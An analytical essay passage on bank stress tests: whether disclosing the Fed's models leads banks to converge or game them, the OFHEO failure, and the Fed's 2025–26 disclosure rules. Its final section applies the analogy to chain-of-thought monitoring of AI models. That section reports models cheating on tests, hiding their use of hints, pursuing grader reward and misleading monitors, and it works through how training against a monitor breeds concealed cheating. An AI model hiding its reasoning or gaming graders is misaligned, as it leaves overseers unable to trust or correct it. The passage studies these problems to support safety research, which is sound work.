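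If testing made banks more alike, those that Congress exempted in the 2018 law should have started to become less alike. Gandhi and Purnanandam kept counting the exempted banks as tested until 2020 and report only that their results are the same when the data end in 2018.

Evidence from Europe points the other way. *Gaming the test?* (Cuzzola, Barbieri and Hałaj, 2025) compared tested banks with similar untested ones around the EU-wide tests of 2021 and 2023. Banks improved their capital ratios for show before the tests began, especially those that went on to do worst. But tested banks' portfolios became less similar, and stayed that way afterwards. One difference that may matter is that European banks mostly calculate their own losses under a common method, while the Fed applies its own models to every bank.

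None of these studies isolates the effect of visibility. Detailed reporting, a common scenario, published results and penalties were all introduced within a few years of one another, and any of them could have changed how banks behaved. One finding suggests that visibility was not the main cause. In a later version of their paper, presented in March 2024, Gandhi and Purnanandam reported that similarity increased especially strongly among smaller tested banks, such as regional banks. Many of these ran the test themselves and never sent the Fed loan-by-loan reports. If the tests did make these banks more alike, a shared scenario and the wish to pass seem to have been enough.

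### Would more similar banks fail together?

A correlation between daily returns is only a rough guide to joint failure, because it mostly measures how investors react to ordinary news, and banks fail on a few extraordinary days. To get a sense of scale, suppose two banks each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, and each fails if its asset losses exceed its capital. If their losses follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.10, the chance that both fail is about 0.02%. Raising the correlation to 0.40 more than quadruples that chance, to about 0.09%.

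More capital has the opposite effect. If both banks hold a third more capital against the same assets, each has a 0.1% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail drops to 0.003%, even with a correlation of 0.40. About 15% more capital would cancel the effect of the higher correlation.

Tested banks' capital ratios have risen by far more than that since 2009, so by this calculation joint failure should have become much less likely. But the calculation understates the risk, because extreme losses are more common, and coincide more often, than a normal distribution implies. The capital ratios also depend on regulators' estimates of how risky each asset is, so if banks moved into assets whose main risk the regulators overlooked, their ratios would make them look safer than they were.

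Bräuning and Fillat argue that banks with poor results should enter the next downturn in a stronger position because they cut the loans most sensitive to a recession. If so, their convergence would make them less likely to fail together in the kind of crisis that the Fed tests, and more likely to do so only in other kinds.

### The bank failures of 2023

One of those other kinds seemed to occur in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rose steeply, the bonds lost value, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed on 10 March. Signature Bank failed two days later, after a run by depositors whose balances mostly exceeded the deposit insurance limit. First Republic, which had made many low-rate mortgages, failed on 1 May.

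According to an opinion article from Informa Connect, a conference organiser, even the Fed's 2026 scenario assumes that interest rates fall in a recession. Long-term bonds gain value when rates fall, so the assets that ruined Silicon Valley Bank could make a similar bank look safer in the test. A test can include interest rates and still miss the danger if it moves them in only one direction.

The failures do not fit the rest of the account well, though, because none of the three banks had taken the Fed's own test. Signature and First Republic had no holding company for the Fed to test, and Silicon Valley Bank was due to take its first test in 2024. All three were large enough to have run their own tests until the 2018 law exempted them, and they belonged to the group of mid-sized banks in which Gandhi and Purnanandam found the most convergence. But Silicon Valley Bank bought most of its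 bonds in 2020 and 2021, after that exemption, so it probably did not buy them to pass a stress test.

Large tested banks also held long-term bonds that had lost value, but they had steadier deposits and more varied business, and none of the American ones failed. In the tests published three months later, all 23 banks stayed above their minimum capital despite $541 billion in projected losses, according to Banking Exchange's *Largest banks could weather severe recession stress tests show*. Those results were little help in judging the banks' exposure to losses on long-term bonds, because the scenario was again a recession with falling interest rates.

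## Should an overseer reveal the model it judges by?

American banks became more alike during years when the Federal Reserve kept the full workings of its models secret, so banks can converge without full disclosure. Full disclosure might still make them converge more. An American regulator once published the full workings of its model, for a test that covered only two companies.

### A public test that stood still

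Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders or guarantee them against default. In June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. A 1992 law created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise them and required it to use a stress test to calculate how much capital the two companies needed. OFHEO was also legally required to disclose the model, and it published every scenario, equation and parameter.

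Frame, Gerardi and Willen describe the test in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015). OFHEO estimated from past loans how often borrowers default or repay early, then applied those estimates to the companies' current loans over ten imaginary years. In those years, interest rates moved sharply up or down, and house prices followed the path they had taken in one southern region from 1984 to 1993. Each company needed enough capital to last the ten years, plus 30% for management and operational risks.

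The rule took effect in 2002, after almost a decade of work. Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that companies meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac met it in all 24 quarters up to June 2008. On 6 September 2008 the government took control of both, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion, equal to about 3.6% of the mortgages they had held or guaranteed.

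Frame and colleagues ran the published equations for 2000 to 2010 and compared the forecasts with what happened. During the crisis, four to five times as many borrowers defaulted as the model predicted. OFHEO had estimated the model on mortgages made between 1979 and 1997. It never re-estimated the model or added variables such as credit scores or how well lenders had documented borrowers' income, although lending practices had changed a great deal.

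Updating the model would have helped. When Frame and colleagues re-estimated it every quarter on recent loans, its default forecasts rose substantially from 2005. If the model had also included the extra variables, the test would have revealed a shortage of capital a year before the companies failed. The scenario was also too mild. House prices in the test rose for the first ten quarters and fell by 11%, compared with a fall of 18% in reality. With the improved model and the actual fall in prices, the test would have revealed the shortage by the end of 2006.

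Frame and colleagues suggest that publishing the model may be one reason OFHEO never updated it. The equations were part of a formal regulation, so any material change would have been cumbersome. But this burden came from having to amend a regulation, and a supervisor could in principle publish a model that it is free to change.

The case does not show that publication made the two companies converge. They were alike from the start, because the law confined both to the same part of the mortgage market. The test also gave them little reason to game it, since between 2003 and 2007 it never required Freddie Mac to hold more than 2% capital, while a separate legal minimum required 3.0 to 4.5%. Gaming might have helped to keep the test's requirement that low, because a poorly documented loan scored the same as a well-documented one. But comparing forecasts with defaults can't show why the companies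 bought the poorly documented ones.

Publication did not lead anyone to correct the model in time, either. Anyone could read the equations, and prominent economists praised the test, but outsiders lacked the companies' loan-by-loan data. Frame and colleagues had to use a commercial dataset instead. They worked out what had gone wrong seven years too late, though they could do so because the model had been published.

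### What a secret test does to lending

Publishing a stress test model lets banks exploit its errors, but keeping it secret can deter them from making worthwhile loans. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) compares these drawbacks in a theoretical model with one bank and one regulator.

The bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky loan, and knows what the loan would be worth in a crisis. The regulator has only its stress test model's estimate of that value. The bank prefers the loan whatever its value in a crisis, but society benefits only if that value is high enough. A bank that chooses the safe asset always passes the test, but one that makes the loan passes only if the regulator's estimate reaches the pass mark. If it fails, it must give up the loan and suffers a further cost, such as a fall in its share price.

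Suppose a loan of 100 is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 in a crisis, and the regulator's estimate can be wrong by up to 20 in either direction. Society gains 10 from a loan worth 60 and loses 10 from a loan worth 40, so it wants only loans worth at least 50. The pass mark is also 50.

If the regulator reveals its estimate beforehand, the bank makes every loan with an estimate of 50 or more, even one it knows to be worth 35. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to consider the risk of failing. A cautious bank, for which failing costs three times as much as the loan would earn, lends only if it has at least a 75% chance of passing, so the loan must be worth at least 60. It therefore turns down loans worth between 50 and 60 that society would like it to make.

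The regulator can solve this problem by lowering the secret test's pass mark to 40. The cautious bank then makes every loan worth 50 or more and no others. Leitner and Williams prove that a regulator who can freely choose the pass mark always does better with full secrecy than with full disclosure. This is because, if the regulator hides a published estimate but keeps the same pass mark, the bank either still makes all the good loans and drops only bad ones, or starts to refuse good loans. In the second case, the regulator can lower the pass mark until the bank accepts the good loans again, and more of them will then pass than before.

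But full secrecy is not always best. Suppose a bank is eager to lend because failing would cost it only a third of what the loan would earn. It lends whenever it has at least a 25% chance of passing, so with a pass mark of 40 it makes loans worth as little as 30. To deter it from every loan worth less than 50, the regulator would have to raise the pass mark to 60, and a loan worth exactly 50 would then fail three times in four.

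The regulator can do better here by revealing only whether its estimate is above or below a cutoff. If the bank hears "below", it knows the loan is likely to fail and lends only if it is confident in the loan's value. If it hears "above", it lends regardless, so some bad loans get through. The table shows how much of the greatest possible benefit to society each policy achieves in this example.

| | Cautious bank | Eager bank |
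|---|---|---|
| Reveal the estimate, pass mark 50 | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Keep it secret, pass mark 50 | 94.7% | 96.0% |
| Keep it secret, pass mark 40 | 99.7% | 93.0% |
| Reveal only whether it reaches 55, pass mark 48 | 95.2% | 96.9% |

This matches the general pattern Leitner and Williams find. The regulator does best with secrecy and an easy test when the bank has little appetite for the risky asset, and with partial disclosure and a harder test when the bank's appetite is large. For some parameter values, the regulator can do even better by sending the same message for its lowest and highest estimates.

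Full disclosure can be better than secrecy if banks differ greatly and the regulator has to use the same pass mark for all of them. Suppose one bank lends only if it is certain to pass, and another lends if it has any chance of passing. The best single pass mark for a secret test is 40. It achieves 93.3% of the possible benefit on average, compared with 94.7% if the regulator reveals its estimates. A mark low enough to reassure the first bank lets the second make too many bad loans. When the regulator reveals its estimates, it no longer matters how much each bank fears failing.

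The Fed applies the same models and minimum ratios to 32 very different banks, so this exception could be relevant. Partial disclosure also works only if the regulator can commit to its disclosure rule. If it can't, it may realistically have to choose between revealing everything and revealing nothing.

It is unclear how much secrecy deters useful lending in practice. Leitner and Williams cite a 2016 study by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino, which suggests that banks made fewer mortgages while they were unsure how a new mortgage rule would work. Uncertainty about a stress test could have a similar effect. But since 2020 a bank with a poor result has usually faced a higher capital buffer, which is probably less frightening than failing the test outright.

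A model with a single bank can't show whether disclosure makes banks fail together, but Leitner and Williams warn that banks' holdings could become more correlated if the Fed illustrates its models with hypothetical loan portfolios. A bank that copied such a portfolio would know in advance how the Fed would score it.

### From partial to full disclosure

The Fed had raised a similar concern itself in December 2017, when it proposed to reveal more about its models but warned that full disclosure could make the largest banks' holdings more correlated, and so leave the financial system more vulnerable to a shock. Under the compromise it made final in *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (2019), the Fed would explain certain equations and key variables and show how its models scored hypothetical loan portfolios, but it would not publish the models in full.

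Banks kept complaining that even careful preparation could bring an unexpected and costly result. In December 2024 the Fed announced plans to revise its stress test. That same month, industry groups representing banks such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs sued the Fed for more transparency and a say in the rules, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, as disappointed that the Board had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable.

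In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the equations, variables and assumptions of its stress test models. It also proposed to seek public comment on its scenarios every year, and on any material change to the models before the change takes effect. The Board voted 6–1 to seek comment on the proposal, according to *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* in the trade publication GRIP. The final rules, which the Board adopted in September 2026, are essentially the same as the proposal, according to 鲍.

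### One model for every bank

Governor Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair for supervision, cast the only vote against the final rules. He had already listed ten objections to the proposal, two of which directly concern fragility. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would invest less in their own risk management and concentrate on the Fed's models. This could lead to a model monoculture, in which all institutions rely on the same risk model, usually the overseer's. He also predicted that banks would crowd into the assets that the Fed's models treat favourably.

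These dangers can arise separately. Banks in a model monoculture may hold different assets and still all overlook the same kind of risk. Suppose ten banks each have their own model, and each model has a 20% chance of missing a new risk, independently of the others. The chance that at least five banks miss it is about 3%. If all ten switch to a Fed model that misses such risks only 10% of the time, each bank has a better model than before. But the chance that at least five miss the risk rises to 10%, because all ten now miss it together.

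Banks' own models are not really independent, since banks learn from the same past recessions and often hire the same consultants. The more their models' mistakes overlap, the less diversity is lost when banks switch to the overseer's model. If that model is much better, having every bank use it could even be an improvement.

To crowd into the same assets, banks only need to know where the Fed's model is too lenient. Suppose there are ten types of loan, and the model projects losses of 4% on one of them when the true figure is 7%. Each of ten banks is willing to move 5% of its assets into whichever type it thinks has underestimated losses. If the model is secret and the banks guess differently, each type attracts about 0.5% of their combined assets. If the model is public, they all find the same error and move 5% of their combined assets into that one type.

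Barr expected banks to do this by comparing the Fed's loss estimates with their own and buying assets where the Fed's were lower. He also expected more window dressing, meaning temporary changes that make a bank look safer on the day of the test. Some banks might use hedges that reduce their losses in the test but that they could not maintain in a real crisis.

According to Barr, the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate how much this would lower capital. His own statement doesn't include an estimate either. He did calculate the effect of a separate problem, the proposed new models for credit, market and operational risk, which would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about one percentage point, or $115 billion.

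That figure measures how much more lenient the new models are, and the Fed could have made the same changes in secret. According to the proposal, a new model of banks' revenue would largely offset those changes. Barr doubted that the offset would last, partly because the revenue model relies on estimates from the banking industry, which gives banks a reason to make their estimates more optimistic.

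One of the changes does bear on fragility. Barr objected that the new mortgage model no longer let losses vary by region. If a test scores a mortgage in an overheated city the same as one elsewhere, banks have no capital reason to avoid that city, and every bank knows this once the model is public.

A good reply to Barr on gaming is that banks could already infer much of how the secret models worked. Glasserman and Tangirala found that the Fed's projected loss rates followed much the same pattern each year, so a bank that had taken several tests knew roughly which types of loan the Fed considered risky. But it did not know which features of an individual loan mattered, and full publication reveals them. The added danger therefore depends on how much banks can gain by choosing among loans of the same type.

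### Fairness, mistakes and predictable capital

Supporters of disclosure rely partly on legal arguments, which don't depend on how disclosure affects financial stability. In a February 2026 letter to the Fed, SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms and banks, and other industry groups argued that the models and scenarios have the force of law because they set binding capital requirements. They said the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution and the law on how federal agencies make rules therefore both require the Fed to publish them and invite comment. If courts agreed, the Fed would have to disclose its models however much gaming followed, unless it stopped using the test to set capital requirements.

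Another argument for disclosure is that outsiders can find mistakes. In a statement supporting the proposal, a Board member predicted that public feedback would improve the models and scenarios, and that transparency would give people confidence that the test is fair (Federal Reserve, 2025). Outsiders may well know things the Fed does not, especially banks that have made a certain kind of loan for decades.

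Barr answers that banks will report the mistakes that make them hold too much capital and keep quiet about those that let them hold too little. Suppose a model has ten errors. Five overstate banks' losses by $1 billion each and five understate them by the same amount, so the total is right. If the banks get the first five corrected, the model has half as many errors, but it now understates total losses by $5 billion, and banks can exploit every error that remains.

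Other people could report the remaining errors, but they have less reason to study the models. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* records only five comments on those scenarios. The number doesn't measure their quality, but with so few participants, the banks' own views could easily dominate. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, wrote to the Fed about the scenarios.

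The third benefit is predictability. Bowman complained in 2024 that the results, and therefore banks' capital requirements, changed too much from year to year. The Fed now expects its reforms to cut this volatility by about half. Most of that reduction would probably come from averaging rather than disclosure. From 2028, the Fed will base a bank's buffer on the average of its last two results, if it took the test in both years. A two-year average changes each year by half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years earlier, so if results vary independently from year to year, averaging alone would halve the typical change.

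Disclosure offers a different kind of predictability, because a bank that has the full model can calculate how much capital a new loan will require before making it. This can keep a cautious bank from refusing good loans for fear of the test. But the bank can also use the same calculation to find bad loans whose risk the test underestimates.

Barr also saw a danger in predictability. Banks hold some capital above what regulators require, partly in case the next test goes badly. If they can predict the result, they may hold less of it. Suppose a bank has to hold 10% and keeps a further 2% in case the requirement rises. If it reduces the extra capital to 1%, its total capital falls by a twelfth even though the requirement hasn't changed. Shareholders would see this as efficient, but the bank would have less capital to absorb losses that no test predicted.

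### Can a public model keep up?

OFHEO's model failed mainly because it went out of date, and Barr feared that the Fed's models would also go out of date. Banks invent new products, so the models need frequent changes, and each material change will now have to go through public comment. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) called the Fed's decision to freeze capital buffers until 2027 an example of the stagnation he had predicted, because the old buffers did not reflect the banks' latest risks.

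The comparison with OFHEO is only partly fair. The Fed froze the buffers for a limited period during a change of system, whereas OFHEO left its model alone for as long as its rule was in force. The Fed has also kept revising its models, and when it adopted the final rules, it asked for comments on a better model of banks' non-interest income that would take more account of differences in how banks earn money. But if the Fed discovers an urgent flaw, it may have to choose between using a model it knows to be wrong and consulting the public about a weakness that banks can then exploit.

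Disclosure is also hard to reverse. Barr pointed out that if publishing the models proves a mistake, the Fed cannot make them secret again without changing them materially. He thought the Fed should have asked the public whether to publish the models before publishing them. A regulator that keeps its models secret can still publish them later, so it has some reason to wait if it is unsure how much gaming would follow. But waiting does harm if secrecy is unfair to banks or prevents good loans.

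One change in the final rules makes some gaming harder. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes a bank the larger loss will count, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Fed, bankaların stres testine yönelik değişiklikleri tamamladı* (2026). Suppose oil prices rise in one shock and fall in the other. A bank that would gain 5 from the rise and lose 5 from the fall now scores a loss of 5, so it can't do well just by betting on one direction. But if banks know both shocks in advance, they can still prepare for those two and all remain exposed to a third.

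This partly addresses crowding in trading books, but not model monoculture. The changes Anadolu Ajansı lists include no new requirement for banks to maintain independent models and no limit on how similar their holdings may become. Bowman defended the final rules on other grounds. According to 鲍, she said a transparent, detailed and risk-sensitive test would give the public more assurance that capital requirements reflect the risks banks take.

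She had come closer to answering the objection in 2024. The ABA Banking Journal (2024), published by the American Bankers Association, an industry group, quotes her as saying that disclosure would not undermine the goal of having a regulator's model "separate and distinct" from the banks' own. The Fed will still build its own model, but the two will remain distinct only if banks keep building theirs. The Fed's model determines banks' stress capital buffers, so a bank that pays to develop a second model gets no reduction in its buffer for avoiding a risk that the Fed's model misses.

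Banks still have reason to keep their own models, since they want to avoid losses whether or not the Fed measures them. Supervisors can give them another reason by assessing how well they plan their own capital, as earlier stress tests did, according to a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025). PwC's *Our Take* (2025) reports that Barr would go further and stop using the test results to set the buffers. Banks would then have much less to gain from copying the Fed's model.

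## Does acting on an AI system's visible reasoning make that reasoning less reliable?

A bank that knows how a stress test scores each loan can choose loans to suit the test. Similarly, an AI model's chain of thought can come to suit its monitor, mostly because training changes what the model writes. Whether this happens depends on what the developer does after reading the chain of thought.

### Why the reasoning is worth reading

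Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a chain of thought may expose misbehaviour. Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing down intermediate steps, and on easier tasks a model may write out its reasoning from habit. Monitoring is more reliable when the model needs to write out its reasoning, because a model can lose a habit and still do the task. If a cyberattack takes long planning, a model can't carry it out without writing plans, though it may still leave out the incriminating part.

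Developers usually reward reasoning models for their answers, without rewarding or penalising the chain of thought. It can therefore contain things developers penalise in answers, such as an intention to cheat. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

Models don't reliably disclose their reasoning out of habit alone. Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer and checked that the models were using the hints. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it only 25% of the time. Researchers who examined the internal activity of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found signs in about 29% of transcripts that it suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

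A chain of thought can also mislead. In a 2026 security test, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Its chain of thought repeatedly contained the claim that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic found clear evidence in the test environment that it was on the real internet. A monitor that relied on that claim would have classified the upload as harmless.

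### Reading, blocking and training

A developer can read a monitor's findings to learn how the model behaves, use them to block or correct particular actions, or train the model on them. Reading the findings and blocking actions don't change the model, although a model that detects a block may try something else within the same task.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a grader, such as a program that runs tests or another AI model, scores each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. If the score depends partly on the chain of thought, training favours reasoning that scores well, whether or not the behaviour behind it has improved.

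Suppose a model is learning to write code, and the grader's tests don't distinguish honest solutions from cheating. The model works honestly on 60% of tasks and passes the tests on half of those. It cheats and mentions the cheating in its chain of thought on 36%, and cheats without mentioning it on 4%. Cheating always passes the tests. A monitor that reads the chain of thought catches all the cheating the model mentions and none of the rest.

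If the developer only blocks what the monitor flags, undetected cheating stays at 4% of tasks. Suppose instead that the developer gives every flagged attempt a score of 0. Honest work then scores 0.5 on average, open cheating 0 and concealed cheating 1. If each round of training changes the share of each approach in proportion to its average score, the shares develop as follows.

| | Tasks the monitor flags | Tasks on which the model cheats |
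|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36% | 40% |
| After one round | 0% | 12% |
| After two rounds | 0% | 21% |
| After three rounds | 0% | 35% |
| After four rounds | 0% | 52% |

The first round is a real improvement. By the fourth round, the model cheats more than it did at the start, and the monitor detects none of it.

Training on the chain of thought would have worked if the model had never cheated without saying so, because later rounds would have had no concealed cheating to reinforce. It would also have worked if other checks had caught more than half of the concealed cheating, since honest work would then have earned more. If the monitor were kept out of training, open and concealed cheating would both earn 1, and the model would cheat on 91% of tasks after four rounds. But the monitor would still catch nine in ten cheats, so the developer would know that the tests needed repair.

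Research on small language models supports the logic of this example. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In a simple form of the equation, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and relative reward (reward divided by its average). In the experiment, a trait that did nothing to earn reward still spread if it tended to accompany good actions, but a trait that no response displayed could not spread. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that developers can more accurately predict how behaviours will spread by combining how common each one is before reinforcement learning and how much reward it brings. A related equation predicted the gains in each component of reward across 318 training runs, with a correlation of 0.79. Neither result is specifically about concealment.

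In March 2025, OpenAI published direct evidence that models learn to hide their intent if training puts enough pressure on the chain of thought. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on the work, explains this finding. The main disagreement is still over how much pressure is enough.

### Pressure without a penalty

A developer can select for less reliable reasoning without ever scoring it. Suppose it trains ten models, has a monitor read their reasoning, and releases one of the models flagged least often. Five of the models cheat on 2% of tasks and always mention it, so the monitor flags 2% of their work. The other five cheat on 10% of tasks but mention it only one time in ten, so the monitor flags 1%. The developer will release one of these five, even though they cheat five times as often.

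This pressure is much weaker than the pressure from training. A choice among ten candidates conveys at most about 3.3 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of ten), while reinforcement learning can draw on millions of scores. But the pressure can accumulate if the developer repeats the choice and builds each new generation on the last candidate chosen. Korbak and colleagues describe a similar "evolutionary pressure" when developers use a monitor to find and repair training tasks that reward cheating. These repairs are worth making, but they leave behind the kind of cheating the monitor missed.

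Rewarding good-looking answers can also affect the chain of thought, because the same parts of the network help produce both. If the people who rate answers can see the reasoning, their preferences about it may also influence training. Other threats to the reasoning's reliability are unrelated to monitoring. Length penalties may lead a model to leave out steps, and much longer reinforcement learning may make its writing less like ordinary English.

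Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model. But they think a developer might be right to supervise a model's reasoning if doing so made the model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor.

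### How monitorable are current models?

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, give the details of OpenAI's attempt to measure this. They use three kinds of test.

An intervention test changes the model's instructions, such as by adding a hint, and checks whether the monitor can detect that the change influenced the answer. A process test uses problems with only a few known solutions, such as a physics question that requires one of three methods. If the model answers correctly, the monitor should find one of those methods in the chain of thought. An outcome-property test checks whether the monitor can detect something that researchers can establish from the result alone. For example, if a model passes the tests on an impossible coding task, it must have cheated, and the monitor should detect the cheating.

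The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.76. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Accuracy would be misleading because a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate if only 1% of attempts involve cheating.

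Intervention tests must adjust for the chance that a model would have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it chooses that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. The hint must then account for at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or 71%. The monitor gets the maximum score for catching positive cases if it detects the hint's influence in at least 71% of the hinted answers.

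Guan and colleagues found most leading models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Models that wrote longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and monitorability scores were generally low when the chains were short. A developer can therefore often make a system easier to monitor by choosing a smaller model that reasons for longer, though this uses more computing power for about the same ability.

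The researchers also followed two large training runs, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Average monitorability rose early in both and then stayed mostly level, apart from a considerable drop midway through the Codex Max run. These changes largely tracked the length of the chain of thought. This is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning need not destroy monitorability, but both runs were at one company, and neither directly rewarded or penalized the content of the reasoning.

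To check that the tests could detect damage, OpenAI rewarded a smaller model for uninformative reasoning. The model's monitorability fell sharply, mostly because it wrote much less. In another run, OpenAI penalised the model for mentioning any of three topics, including cheating. Only one of 13 evaluations showed a drop, and that drop was small. The researchers suspect that these topics rarely came up in training. The result suggests that narrow pressure may do only narrow damage, which an average across many evaluations can easily miss.

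The tests also have weaknesses. Guan and colleagues used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may have favored the OpenAI models being tested if the monitors and tested models share habits of expression. Process tests can't measure false alarms, because a model that reaches the wrong answer may still have used a valid method.

Outside researchers who reran some of the published tests found further problems. Intervention tests count only questions on which the hint reliably changes the model's answer. With three smaller models, about 16% of the questions in one science set qualified, and about 3 to 5% in a mathematics set. Different questions qualified for different models, so the models' scores were not strictly comparable. Some coding tasks that were meant to be impossible also had valid solutions. One required a solution of at most 96 characters, and a model found one with 93. The test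 would have counted this honest solution as cheating and penalized the monitor for not flagging it.

The critics also argue that detecting harmful actions matters most for safety, and that only outcome-property tests measure whether a monitor can do this. A model that openly says it used a professor's hint may still conceal an attempt at sabotage.

### Learning what the grader wants

In the coding example, concealed cheating spread because it happened to score well. A model may also work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour, and counts a monitor that watches a model in use as a grader. A reward-seeking model that believes a monitor is scoring its reasoning therefore has a motive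 to write what the monitor will accept.

Such a model is hard to identify, because it behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues told the two apart by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

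The researchers ran this test on early and late versions of o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 24% when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, widening the gap from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial style choices, such as which quotation marks to use.

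Reading the chain of thought would catch only some reward-seeking. In tests designed to bring it out, the o3 versions wrote about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%, so at least about a fifth of those actions came with no written mention of a grader. Nobody had penalised these versions for what they wrote, so a chain of thought can be incomplete even without training against it.

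The finding may not apply to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too different to produce it, but the result is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning generally produces reward-seeking.

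Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a model makes 10,000 training attempts, split evenly among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in 5,000 attempts if there are two kinds, but in only 100 if there are a hundred. A habit of working out what the grader checks can earn reward in all 10,000 in either case.

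In the toy model, reward-seeking that was very rare at first could become dominant if the training was varied enough. Developers want varied training because it makes models more useful, so many of them may be strengthening reward-seeking. This is still a hypothesis, and the Olmo result suggests that a general tendency may be too weak to matter in a particular model.

### Policies and lapses

OpenAI's policy is not to reward or penalise the style or content of the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Guan and colleagues say this separation is incomplete. For instance, deliberative alignment, one of OpenAI's methods for teaching models its safety rules, includes one step that selects for the content of the chain of thought.

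Anthropic's position used to be less clear. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, attributes the exposure of Claude Opus 4's reasoning to unclear priorities about whether to avoid it. It also discusses a later lapse, which Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had shown Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01% of its episodes, mostly near the end of training.

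Redwood estimates that checking 100 random examples of what the reward system received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of the examples were faulty, the chance of missing them all would be about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had only about a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. Redwood adds that Anthropic's case for the models' safety did not rely much on the chain of thought, so the errors weakened that case less than they might have.

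OpenAI has also had lapses. It built a system to detect them and found that graders had seen the chains of thought of several recent models, including in 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that this probably did little damage, because access to the reasoning had no measurable effect on the graders' scores and monitorability stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the lapse would otherwise have caused.

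The remaining concern is that training may have suppressed rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or 15 in every million attempts overall, and the grader marked it down each time. The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish while the rest of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same. The training may have been so large that even this fraction of it exceeds the amount used in most experiments on the subject. The reviewer put the chance that training suppressed something of this kind at about 3%.

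Even then, a monitor might catch the model planning a harmful action. The developer would mainly have lost a way to find evidence of the model's goals before it acted. The reviewer also warned against focusing too much on accidental grading, since pressure on answers and training on older models' outputs might damage the chain of thought more.

### One model or many

The March 2025 finding and OpenAI's deliberate experiments are strong evidence that enough direct pressure can make a single model's reasoning less informative. This poses no danger if the model stops writing about cheating because it has stopped cheating. A system of many models becomes more fragile only if their reasoning starts to omit the same information and they then misbehave in the same circumstances.

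The disclosed lapses show how the visible reasoning of several models could become less reliable at the same time. A single error at Anthropic exposed the reasoning of three models. But the disclosures establish only that exposure, and nobody has shown that all three models learned to omit the same things.

OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, and Redwood Research warns that this could pass on uninformative reasoning. In the coding example, training on the monitor's findings was safe for a model that had never concealed its cheating, but failed for one that already concealed it on 4% of tasks. A new model that learned even a little concealment from an older one would start out like the second model, before anyone had penalised its reasoning.

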